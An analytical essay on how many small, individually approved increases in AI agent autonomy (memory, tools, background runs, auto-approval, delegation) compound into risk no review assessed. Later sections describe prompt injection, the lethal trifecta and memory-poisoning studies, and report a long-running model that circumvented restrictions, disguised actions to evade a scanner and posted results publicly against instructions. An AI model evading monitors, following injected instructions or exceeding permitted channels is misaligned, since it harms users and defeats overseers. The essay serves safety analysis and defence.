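# Cumulative risk from small, individually approved increases in AI autonomy

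## What a release review compares, and what counts as an increase in autonomy

Cumulative autonomy risk is the risk that builds up when a developer makes many small increases in an AI product's freedom to act and approves each one separately. Chat assistants, coding tools and office software have gained memory, access to other programs, the ability to work while the user is away, and settings that let them act without asking first. Developers check each new model, feature or setting in a release review before shipping it. If every review only compares the new version with the last one, a product can pass a long series of reviews and become a system that nobody has assessed as a whole. Chemical plants, medical devices and aircraft posed the same problem well before AI products did.

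### The model and the software around it

A language model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a mailbox or retain anything from one call to the next. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, schedules and permissions. It gives the model a list of actions it can request, carries out those requests, stores notes for later and, if the developer configures it to, holds an action until a person approves it.

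Engineers also call this layer a harness. Some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the machinery that runs it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that running systems reassemble the scaffold as they go, so one word can cover both. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic other than the model. Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), makes the same distinction, describing the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and its model, Claude, as the model inside it.

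In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) describes an agent's configuration as six items: the model, the prompt, persistent memory, tools, orchestration logic (the code that decides what runs when) and governance constraints. Even if the model stays the same, a change to any of the other five can alter what the agent does.

Autonomy can therefore rise without a better model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design choice. In the paper's example, the same computer-using model, with the same tools and shared machine, is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes, from operator through collaborator, consultant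 and approver to observer. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search queries once the user has opened a browser. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the research plan, carries it out and asks the user for comments.

Usage data point the same way as this thought experiment, though less clearly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, whereas an increase due to capability alone should have come in jumps. Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. Duration is a rough proxy for autonomy,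 since a faster model finishes sooner, and the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January as the number of users doubled.

A group at ExxonMobil has built the distinction into its internal governance. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate each agent twice, once for what it is technically able to do and once for what the company allows it to do. The capability rating limits the permitted level, which managers then choose according to impact, reversibility and who will answer for mistakes. Zheng and colleagues see one advantage in being able to raise or lower the permitted level without reopening the capability rating. This also means that a capability assessment can remain accurate while the agent's permissions change substantially.

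### Five kinds of autonomy increment

An autonomy increment is one change that lets an AI system do more without a person deciding each step. This definition is broader than that of Feng and colleagues, who separate autonomy from agency (roughly, the capacity to carry out intended actions) and count tools as part of agency. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a still narrower definition, in which autonomy increases only when outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker.

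On either account, a new tool does not count as an increase in autonomy. The wider definition is more useful for a release review, because adding a tool or memory expands what can happen between human decisions. Five kinds of change have this effect.

Memory carries information from one session to another. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes memory's purpose as letting an agent keep context without the user constantly repeating instructions. The user decides less often because an instruction given in March still applies in June.

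Tools and permissions determine which actions the system can take and how far each one reaches. Khoo and colleagues count actions rather than tools, and list internet access, file and data management, and business transactions as separate capabilities. Counting tools is a poor measure because, as they point out, one connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can cover both reading proposed changes and committing code, while several competing search tools all do the same job.

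A system that runs in the background starts work on a schedule or in response to an event, and no user needs to be present. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found this pattern on business platforms. People configure an agent step by step, and once deployed it runs whenever an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved in the task itself.

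Delegation lets an agent assign subtasks to other agents and coordinate them. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the request, human or AI. A sub-agent's user can therefore be another agent, and the sub-agent can consult it at every turn without any person knowing.

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. Auto-approval is any setting that lets actions go ahead without that prompt, with or without an automated check. Claude Code prompts the user before each action by default, and users accept 93% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering account of the product. Users can also confine the tools to a sandbox (an isolated environment), turn off all prompts with a single flag, or choose an "auto mode" that is meant to give the agent high autonomy with little upkeep.

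### What a release review takes in and decides

In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI described how it reviews models before release. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a candidate model goes through automated tests of ability and personality, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and a trial with a small number of users. Models that might be at the frontier, and products that create new kinds of risk, also get red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI then weighs the results and decides whether to launch. In April 2025, the test scores and the user trial looked good, but a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, then began withdrawing it from all users three days after completing the rollout.

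The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a training signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The episode did not involve autonomy, but it shows that good results for individual changes are weak evidence about their combined effect. It also suggests that reviewing the combined model is not enough by itself. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but missed the problem because it had no deployment test for sycophancy.

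What a review examines matters as much as how thorough it is. Testing the model alone can't detect a change in the scaffold. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents they studied had a system card (a published safety report) specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, they found no published internal safety results. They worked from public material up to the end of 2025, and companies may well run tests whose results they never publish.

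### Rolling and fixed baselines

Every release review compares the candidate with a baseline. A rolling baseline moves forward with each release and is usually the previous version. A fixed baseline does not change with each release, and may be the last fully assessed version or an absolute limit.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra uses both rolling and fixed comparisons. Five of its seven headline points compare Astra with the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resists manipulation better, for example, but its reasoning is harder to monitor. It also drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, though readers cannot judge from that ratio alone whether the remaining number is acceptable. The first headline point is that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's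 safety framework, its published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks. This threshold is fixed and does not depend on what Sol could do.

The baseline for permissions can also shift with each release. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which proposes an upgrade check for robot software, lists "permission expansion" as a fault, defined as a request for broader access than the previous version had. The check is sensible, but once someone approves the broader access, it becomes the baseline for the next version. Lonkar proposes comparing each candidate with both the current version and a fixed reference. The candidate must beat the current version on its main objective and stay within a set tolerance of the reference on every capability the developer has chosen to protect. Lonkar has worked this out in theory and in a simulation, but has not tested it on a real agent.

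Reviewers have practical reasons to compare a new model with the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones. OpenAI had also introduced harder benchmarks because models were scoring near the maximum on the earlier ones. To hold a baseline fixed, a developer therefore has to keep the old version available and run it again on the new tests.

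Testing combinations also takes a lot of work. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested every combination of five scaffold components, which took 2⁵ = 32 configurations. Each further component doubles the number, so eight features would need 256 configurations, compared with eight comparisons if reviewers take them one at a time. Reviewers need the full set to learn which combination causes trouble, but they can find out whether the finished product is acceptable by testing only the configuration with everything switched on.

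Developers often document new releases by adding to an existing system card. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026. On September 29 it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that it described as built on existing model and agent capabilities, and in October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documented a further model. This format makes the earlier document the natural point of reference. It doesn't show how carefully OpenAI assessed the additions, since an appendix can contain a full assessment.

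### A mail assistant in eight changes

Version 0 of a hypothetical product is an assistant that reads a user's mail, drafts replies, keeps no memory between sessions and asks for approval before every action. Eight changes follow, each with a reason that an honest reviewer could accept.

| Version | Change | Kind of increment | A fair reason to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persistent memory | Memory | Users stop repeating their preferences, and every action still needs consent |
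| 2 | Web browsing | Tools and permissions | The assistant can check a train time; looking something up alters nothing |
| 3 | Write access to mail and files | Tools and permissions | It sends what it already drafts, after the user confirms |
| 4 | Scheduled background runs | Background running | A summary is ready by morning, and any prompts wait for the user |
| 5 | Saved "do not ask again" rules | Auto-approval | Users choose the rules themselves, for actions they keep approving |
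| 6 | An automated check in place of prompts | Auto-approval | Users accept nearly every prompt anyway, and a check does not get tired |
| 7 | Delegated sub-agents | Delegation | Long jobs finish sooner, with the same tools and the same check |
| 8 | Purchases with stored payment details | Tools and permissions | The user saved the card for this purpose, and the check covers payments |

Version 8 is a different sort of product from version 0. It works at night on months of accumulated notes, reads web pages and messages written by strangers, changes files, sends mail, delegates work to other agents and spends money, and normally no person decides any of it. Reviewers relied on the user's consent when they approved versions 1, 3 and 4, and version 6 largely removes that consent. Comparing version 6 with version 5 does not prompt a reviewer to revisit those earlier approvals.

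On the ExxonMobil scale, version 0 is near the second level, where the agent advises and people act. Version 8 fits the fourth, where people set goals and limits but approve no individual action, and actions may be irreversible. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the third level or below, and ask for significantly stronger justification above it. It is hard to say which of the eight reviews should have required that justification, because the third level allows unapproved actions if they are reversible or come with some mitigation. Anthropic's usage study counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so a strict reader would say the agent passed the third level at version 5, when a saved rule can first let a message go out without a person seeing it. A lenient reader could accept the automated check as mitigation and say this happened only at version 8.

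The claim to be tested is that each change can be reasonable to approve even though no reviewer would have approved all of them at once. The claim would fail if one of the eight changes was a mistake on its own, because the fault would then lie with that review and a stricter reviewer would have been enough. It would also fail if a reviewer shown all of version 8 would have approved it. Models improve between releases, so an automated check that was unreliable when version 1 shipped may be dependable by version 6. In a fair test, therefore, reviewers who approved none of the earlier changes would assess all of version 8, with the model and safeguards it has on the day of the last change.

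The claim is about how reviews are designed, and it doesn't assume bad faith. Nobody in the example hides a result or splits up a large change to get it past a colleague. As the form requires, each reviewer judges whether the new version is acceptable given the one users already have, and that judgment can be correct all eight times.

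## How small relative increases add up

Suppose the mail assistant's eight reviewers had a measure such as the share of test tasks in which the assistant does something its user would have refused, and a rule that no release may raise it by more than a set fraction. How strict the rule is depends on how many releases there are.

### The compounding formula

If the first version has risk R₀ and each new version may exceed the previous one's risk by a fraction e, the second version's risk may be as high as R₀ × (1 + e). The third version is compared with the second, so its limit is R₀ × (1 + e)². After n further releases following the first version, the limit is R₀ × (1 + e)ⁿ, which is the compound interest formula with risk in place of money.

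If each review allows a relative increase in risk of e = 25%, a product can pass eight reviews and end up with about six times its original risk (1.25⁸ ≈ 5.96). A tighter allowance helps less if changes are frequent. At 5%, risk can rise by just under half over eight changes, but over fifty it can reach more than eleven times its original level.

A relative rule also allows larger absolute increases as risk grows. If the failure rate starts at 4%, the first release may add one percentage point. The eighth starts from 19.1% and may add 4.8 points, so a reviewer who applies the same standard throughout can accept an increase almost five times as large for the eighth release as for the first.

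The formula gives an upper limit, which a developer reaches only if every release uses its whole allowance. Since a failure rate cannot pass 100%, a rate that starts at 4% can grow by 25% per release for at most fourteen releases.

### Why comparing neighbouring versions misses the rise

Suppose the true failure rate climbs from 4% to 23.8% in these eight steps, and the developer tests each version on 500 tasks. Version 0 fails about 20 tasks and version 1 about 25. The reviewer has to decide whether the five extra failures mean a worse product or bad luck.

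A z-score is the difference between two measured rates divided by the amount that difference typically varies through chance alone. By convention, a score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, because two equally good versions would differ that much only 5% of the time. For the first step:

- chance variation = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.0131
- z = (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.0131 ≈ 0.76

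| Version | True failure rate | Expected failures in 500 runs | z against previous version | z against version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20 | – | – |
| 1 | 5.0% | 25 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 31 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 39 | 0.97 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 49 | 1.09 | 3.62 |
| 5 | 12.2% | 61 | 1.24 | 4.81 |
| 6 | 15.3% | 76 | 1.40 | 6.15 |
| 7 | 19.1% | 95 | 1.60 | 7.68 |
| 8 | 23.8% | 119 | 1.84 | 9.46 |

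No version's z-score against the previous version reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. When the same 500 runs are compared with version 0 instead, the difference is significant by version 3, and the z-score is about 9.5 for the final version.

These scores assume that each sample matches the true rate exactly, but real samples vary. The first comparison would be significant about 12% of the time and the last about 45%, so testing each version against the previous one would detect roughly two of the eight increases on average. If the developer caught two and completely undid their effect, the other six would still multiply the risk by 1.25⁶, or about 3.8. The developer would need about 6,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase.

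Larger tests would detect smaller increases in risk, but they wouldn't stop the approved increases from compounding. Medical researchers know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is worse than the existing one by no more than a set margin. This is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference. Yet Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can pass and become the comparator for the next trial, so that effectiveness declines over time. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* reports that trials of coronary stents and implantable valves often allowed relative margins above 1.5. Three successive treatments, each tested only against the one before with a margin of exactly 1.5, would permit about 3.4 times the original rate of bad outcomes.

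The problem is worse when a test makes two versions look more alike than they are. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* finds that the chance of wrongly passing a treatment can rise from a nominal 2.5% to 8–10% if a tenth of participants switch to the other arm. A release test has a similar weakness when most of its tasks never use the new feature, because the two versions then behave alike in most runs. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials, which in effect fixes the baseline.

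### Additive growth and changes that lower risk

The sixfold figure holds only if each increase is proportional to the existing risk. That is plausible when a change makes existing faults more frequent or more damaging, as when an assistant that misreads one message in fifty starts handling more messages without supervision. Other changes introduce a separate fault, so the increases add instead of multiplying. If each of the eight changes adds one percentage point, the failure rate triples from 4% to 12%.

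Additive growth is slower but harder to detect. The z-score for the step from 4% to 5% is 0.76, as before, but only about 0.50 for the step from 11% to 12%, because chance variation grows with the rate while the step stays the same size. Comparing 12% with the original 4% gives a z-score of about 4.7. The pattern a real product follows has to be measured, and it depends partly on how the features interact.

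Some releases reduce risk. The general formula multiplies increases and reductions alike, so a 20% cut exactly cancels a 25% rise. Four of each leave risk where it started, while five rises and three cuts leave it at 1.25², or about 1.6 times its starting level. A large improvement can offset several increases. A halving, like the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour flags, would slightly more than offset three rises of 25%.

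A rule that compares only neighbouring versions therefore puts no useful limit on how much risk can grow. Risk need not grow, but that depends on whether improvements happen to keep pace. To find out whether it has grown, a developer has to multiply the factors together or measure the total directly.

### Kahn and the decision nobody makes

Calculating the total increase doesn't show whether anyone wanted it. Cornell economist Alfred Kahn discussed this problem in a 1966 article on what he called "the tyranny of small decisions". His example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. It was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers, so people travelled by car, bus or air when they could and relied on the train when they couldn't. Their choices left the railway with too little revenue, and it closed the line in May 1959, to the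 commuters' dismay.

Kahn argued that customers make small, short-term choices, which the business adds up into a large, long-term one. People who chose the car one journey at a time might not have chosen to lose the train "if that large decision had ever been presented for their explicit consideration". Showing a fresh reviewer all of version 8 tests whether they would approve the combined result of a series of approvals as a single decision, which a risk figure alone cannot establish.

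The railway did eventually make a deliberate decision. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to cases where no one does. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their coastal marshland as hundreds of small tracts were converted, and no authority ever considered how much marsh to keep. Odum thought the public would probably have favoured preservation, though he offered no survey evidence. He blamed incentives as well as oversight, since planners find it easier to rule on one tract than to set a policy for a coast, and higher authorities often leave the matter to lower ones by default.

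A series of release reviews resembles the marshland more than the railway, because a developer can arrive at version 8 without ever deciding to build it. But Kahn's travellers and Odum's landowners were many separate parties, whereas one company approves all eight changes and could consider the total increase at any time.

### Quinn's self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a single, well-informed decision-maker who falls into the trap. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he may never go back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so taking the money always looks sensible. At 1,000 he has $10 million and would gladly return all of it to have the device switched off.

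In *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015), the self-torturer can try different settings every week before choosing, so he knows where the increases lead. He goes wrong because he acts only on the comparison between his present setting and the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes his preferences as a loop, since he prefers each setting to the one below it, yet prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn's example adds a point missing from both the statistics and Kahn: a reviewer can know the final total, agree that it is unacceptable, and still find no particular step to refuse.

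Quinn's remedy was to choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. White objects that this cannot explain the mistake of someone who never made a plan. He would judge the person's choices by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt, even if the person never adopted it. By that standard, a software developer could not defend version 8 by pointing out that it had never set a limit.

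The main reply to Quinn is that the steps are not harmless. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) that repeated trials would reveal differences that a single trial does not. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, illustrate this with a person who calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. If the settings differ in expected pain, at some point another $10,000 no longer makes up for the increase, and the person should stop there.

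Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and not about how often he would use a word. A release reviewer can hardly use that defence, because the reviewer's concern is how often the product fails. A rise in the failure rate from 4% to 5% makes the product worse even if no test of 500 runs can show it. Their other objection applies better to release decisions. If each cigarette brings the same small, independent chance of cancer and the same pleasure, every choice to smoke is identical, and a person who accepts the first has no new reason to refuse the thousandth. A reviewer is in the same position when each increase in autonomy adds a fixed, tiny chance of disaster.

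Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, defends the reply but concedes that it gives little practical help, because nobody at setting 0 can tell where the best stopping point is. He advises going up until one can tell that the best point has passed, and then stopping.

### The case for staged release

Developers who release in stages give much the same advice, which raises a serious objection to everything above. A company that ships eight small changes one at a time can learn from how people use each before making the next, which it can't do if it ships all eight together.

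OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and initially withheld its early model GPT-2 with that in mind. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this method iterative deployment, and adds that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

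The statistics support this argument. With 50,000 monitored sessions per version instead of 500 tests, the z-score for the step from 4% to 5% would be about 7.6. Use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described the limited internal release of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff observed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over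 the next several weeks.

That is good evidence for staged release when there are few users, monitoring is close and the company is willing to stop. Three conditions matter in general, and the first is that harm appears quickly. If a fault takes three months to surface and each monthly release raises the risk by 25%, the risk will have nearly doubled again by the time anyone notices. Budolfson compares the self-torturer's position to a game in which each successful round pays $10,000 and going one round too far costs $100. Carrying on until the first bad result is sensible at those stakes, but it would not be if that result cost $10 million.

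Developers must also trace the harm to the right change. OpenAI caught ChatGPT's sycophancy within days, but could only tentatively attribute it to a combination of changes. A fault that surfaces at version 7 may come from a permission granted at version 3, and a team that compares version 7 only with version 6 will miss the cause.

The third condition is that the developer can reverse the increase, which gets harder once users depend on a feature. Even a quick reversal may not undo what has already happened. During OpenAI's internal trial, the model posted a new training method to a public coding competition, although its instructions were to share results only on the company's Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries.

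Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said publicly that the company's statement subtly favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. A review that approves any version not significantly worse than the last also puts the burden of proof on those who oppose release, and 500 runs per version will usually provide too little evidence to meet it. More deployment data would correct that, but would not by itself limit the total increase, because a reviewer who can measure each 25% rise precisely may still approve all eight under the same rule.

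Each increase in autonomy can reduce the evidence a developer has about a system's mistakes. While the mail assistant asks before every action, its user sees each mistake in time to refuse it, and the refusals give the developer a record. Once the assistant works overnight with an automated check, nobody sees many of its mistakes until they have consequences. OpenAI's session monitor is one way to replace the user's review, but a developer relying on staged release would need to strengthen such monitoring each time it removed human review.

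## How memory, tools, background running and auto-approval combine

When risk compounds, each change raises it by an amount that a large enough test could detect. But some changes add no detectable risk until a second feature is present, when the two together do something that neither could do alone.

Suppose a product has two optional features, A and B. Write R₀ for its failure rate with both off, R(A) and R(B) for the rates with only one on, and R(AB) for the rate with both on. If the features don't affect each other, their increases add, and R(AB) equals R(A) + R(B) − R₀. The interaction is whatever that sum leaves out:

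- interaction = R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R₀

When the interaction between features A and B is positive, their combined risk is greater than the sum of their separate risks. Reviewers of B's release can in principle detect this, because they test a product that already contains A. But they will see it only if their tasks use both features, and a task written to check B may not use A.

### Two safe changes, one unsafe product

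*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured such interactions in an agent whose scaffold rewrites itself from experience, adding to its memory, instructions and tools. The experiment had no attacker. For each task, the researchers took two updates to different parts of the scaffold and ran the agent with neither, with each alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the agent behaved safely with neither update and with each alone, and could still do its job with each alone. R₀, R(A) and R(B) were therefore zero, so any failure with both updates came entirely from their interaction.

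In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use that account.

On a set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 pairs of updates (14%) failed when combined. On a much broader set, 19 of 1,243 pairs (1.5%) failed. On a third set, two of eleven pairs failed, but that is too few pairs to estimate a rate. Another 18 failures occurred only when three updates were combined, even though each update and each pair had been safe. The tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, and a stronger one might notice more of these conflicts. The failure rate also seems to depend heavily on how closely the updates are related, so it can't be applied to a commercial product.

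Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking capabilities separately does not guarantee that a system combining them is safe. If a harm requires two capabilities at once, a system with only one of them cannot cause it, but a system with both can. Spera, who works at an AI company and has a provisional patent on a checking method, concedes that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied the effect for decades. The proof is less informative than his finding that 42.6% of the multi-tool tasks he examined, drawn from public benchmarks, had a step that depended on several capabilities together. Those were ordinary tasks, but harms can arise from combined capabilities in the same way.

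### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

For AI agents, the best-known harm of this kind starts with prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its developer's rules. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user. The attack works because a model receives the user's request and the outside content as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell which instructions to trust.

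Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an instruction in a stranger's message can make it collect private information and send it to the attacker.

The mail assistant starts with two parts of the trifecta, because a mailbox holds private data and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. In version 0 the assistant can only draft, so an injected instruction might spoil a summary but can't cause anything to be sent. Version 2 adds browsing, so untrusted text can also come from anyone who publishes a web page. Version 3 adds the power to send mail, which completes the trifecta even though no single change introduces all three parts.

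A strict reader might put the moment one version earlier, because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an outlet, since the address it requests can carry data. Version 2 avoids this only if its browser opens links from trusted sources and never opens addresses that the assistant composes. The three features also sometimes arrive together. Willison describes a GitHub connector that supplied all of them, and a reviewer could have caught that case by looking at one change.

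Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta gives the example of an email assistant. A developer can make it safer by letting it read email only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check each message before it goes out.

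Versions 3 and 4 of the mail assistant take that last option. From version 5, some messages can go out without a person seeing them, and whether version 6 still satisfies the rule depends on how reliable its automated check is. Evidence on such checks has improved. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that all 720 injection attempts failed in a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, though he wanted more independent confirmation.

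Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, such as those Zhang and colleagues found, and that it suits background processes poorly, because asking a person to approve their actions is disruptive or ineffective. The rule applies within a session and treats each new session as a clean start, but an agent with persistent memory can carry a stranger's instruction from one session into the next.

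### How memory keeps an instruction alive

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested how far such an instruction carries over into later sessions. They ran agents through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using five memory systems. In the main experiment, which used 93 sequences, the attacker's only action was to place an instruction in one tool result in the first session. Each later session began with an empty context, so the instruction could affect it only through memory.

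In 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. The range rose to 30–71% when the researchers refined the instruction's wording for each memory system. With one system, the refined instruction succeeded in only 4% of the sessions where the agent first read it, but took effect later in 30% of sequences. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because a sequence gives the instruction several chances to succeed. Still, a reviewer who tested one session at a time would have seen the 4% but not the later effects.

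With all five memory systems, the agents also wrote new notes that repeated the instruction, so deleting the original entry would leave copies behind.

The planted instruction had less effect when an agent's memory already held many ordinary notes. When Yang and colleagues gave some agents about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack, the instruction influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one system. The more benign notes an agent has, the less likely it is to retrieve the planted one. An assistant with months of notes may therefore be harder to steer with a single message than a new assistant. With one memory system, however, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

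The model makes a large difference too. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured separately whether an assistant saves a false memory from a document, retrieves it later and acts on it. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials. On the 200 trials aimed at an agent's actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it only 15 times. Once a later session had retrieved the memory, between 60% and 89% of tests ended in the action the attacker wanted, depending on the model. The models thus differed most in how often they saved the false memory, and changing the model behind a memory feature could make a product much safer or much less safe even if the feature stays the same.

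### Tools that supply one another

Tools interact because an agent feeds the output of one into the next. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), an automated search for security flaws, found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agent applications. About 83% of them required more than one tool, so a review of individual tools would have missed about 300. The 83% share may be higher than a neutral survey would find, because the search was designed to find multi-tool flaws.

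In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 passed an individual check, giving 211,575 possible pairs. An automated scan flagged 22% of these pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden set of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out. After human reviewers audited a sample, the researchers estimated that only 18% of the flagged pairs were real risks, which is roughly 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600.

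A risky combination doesn't always lead to harm. Given the same harmful request and the same kind of skills, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the forbidden sequence in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often with no skills installed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model determines whether an agent uses the access that the combination gives it. A developer may reasonably rely on a model that refuses, but the model can change in the next release, and reviewers who approved the tools would need to know how much their approval depended on that refusal.

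### Nobody watching, and more agents working

Background running and auto-approval remove chances to stop an attack, though they give the attacker no new data and no new outlet. A user sitting at the screen can notice a strange draft or an unexpected request, even if the product has no formal check. No user is watching a scheduled run at three in the morning, and from version 6 it no longer waits for approval either.

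People already use combinations like this. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers set up agents with persistent memory, their own email accounts, scheduling and unrestricted command-line access. The agents answered routine mail, referred odd cases to their owners, and could edit any file in their workspace, including their operating instructions. An agent that can edit those instructions can make a passing instruction permanent without using its memory feature.

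Delegation increases exposure to injected instructions. If the mail assistant sends five sub-agents to read web pages, any of them can pick up an injected instruction, and the main agent may receive it in a sub-agent's report with no sign of where it came from. It is reassuring that Version 7 gives the sub-agents the same tools and the same check as before, but they can use those tools in more sequences. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) predicts severe security risks as agent teams become common, though the evidence for this forecast is weaker than the evidence on memory.

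### A model built for very long runs

How long a model runs affects the risk from every other feature. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed its long-running model's unwanted behaviour partly because they were suited to shorter tasks. When earlier models met a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. The long-running model often kept looking for a way around it, and in one case found one after about an hour.

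In another case, an automated scanner blocked the model, which then disguised its actions until it could proceed. The purpose was explicit in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that each step in a series can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Many safety controls judge actions one at a time, so they can miss this problem within a single run, just as release reviews can miss it over a series of versions.

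OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training could improve retention. A restriction given at the start may therefore have less effect as the work goes on, even if nobody withdraws it.

Persistence also weakens any check that is less than perfect. Suppose an automated check wrongly passes 1% of harmful attempts. With a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating an identical request may produce the same refusal, which makes success less likely than the formula implies, while a model that learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed. Testing the check on a model that gives up after one refusal would therefore reveal little about how it performs against a model that keeps trying.

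### Nine configurations out of 256

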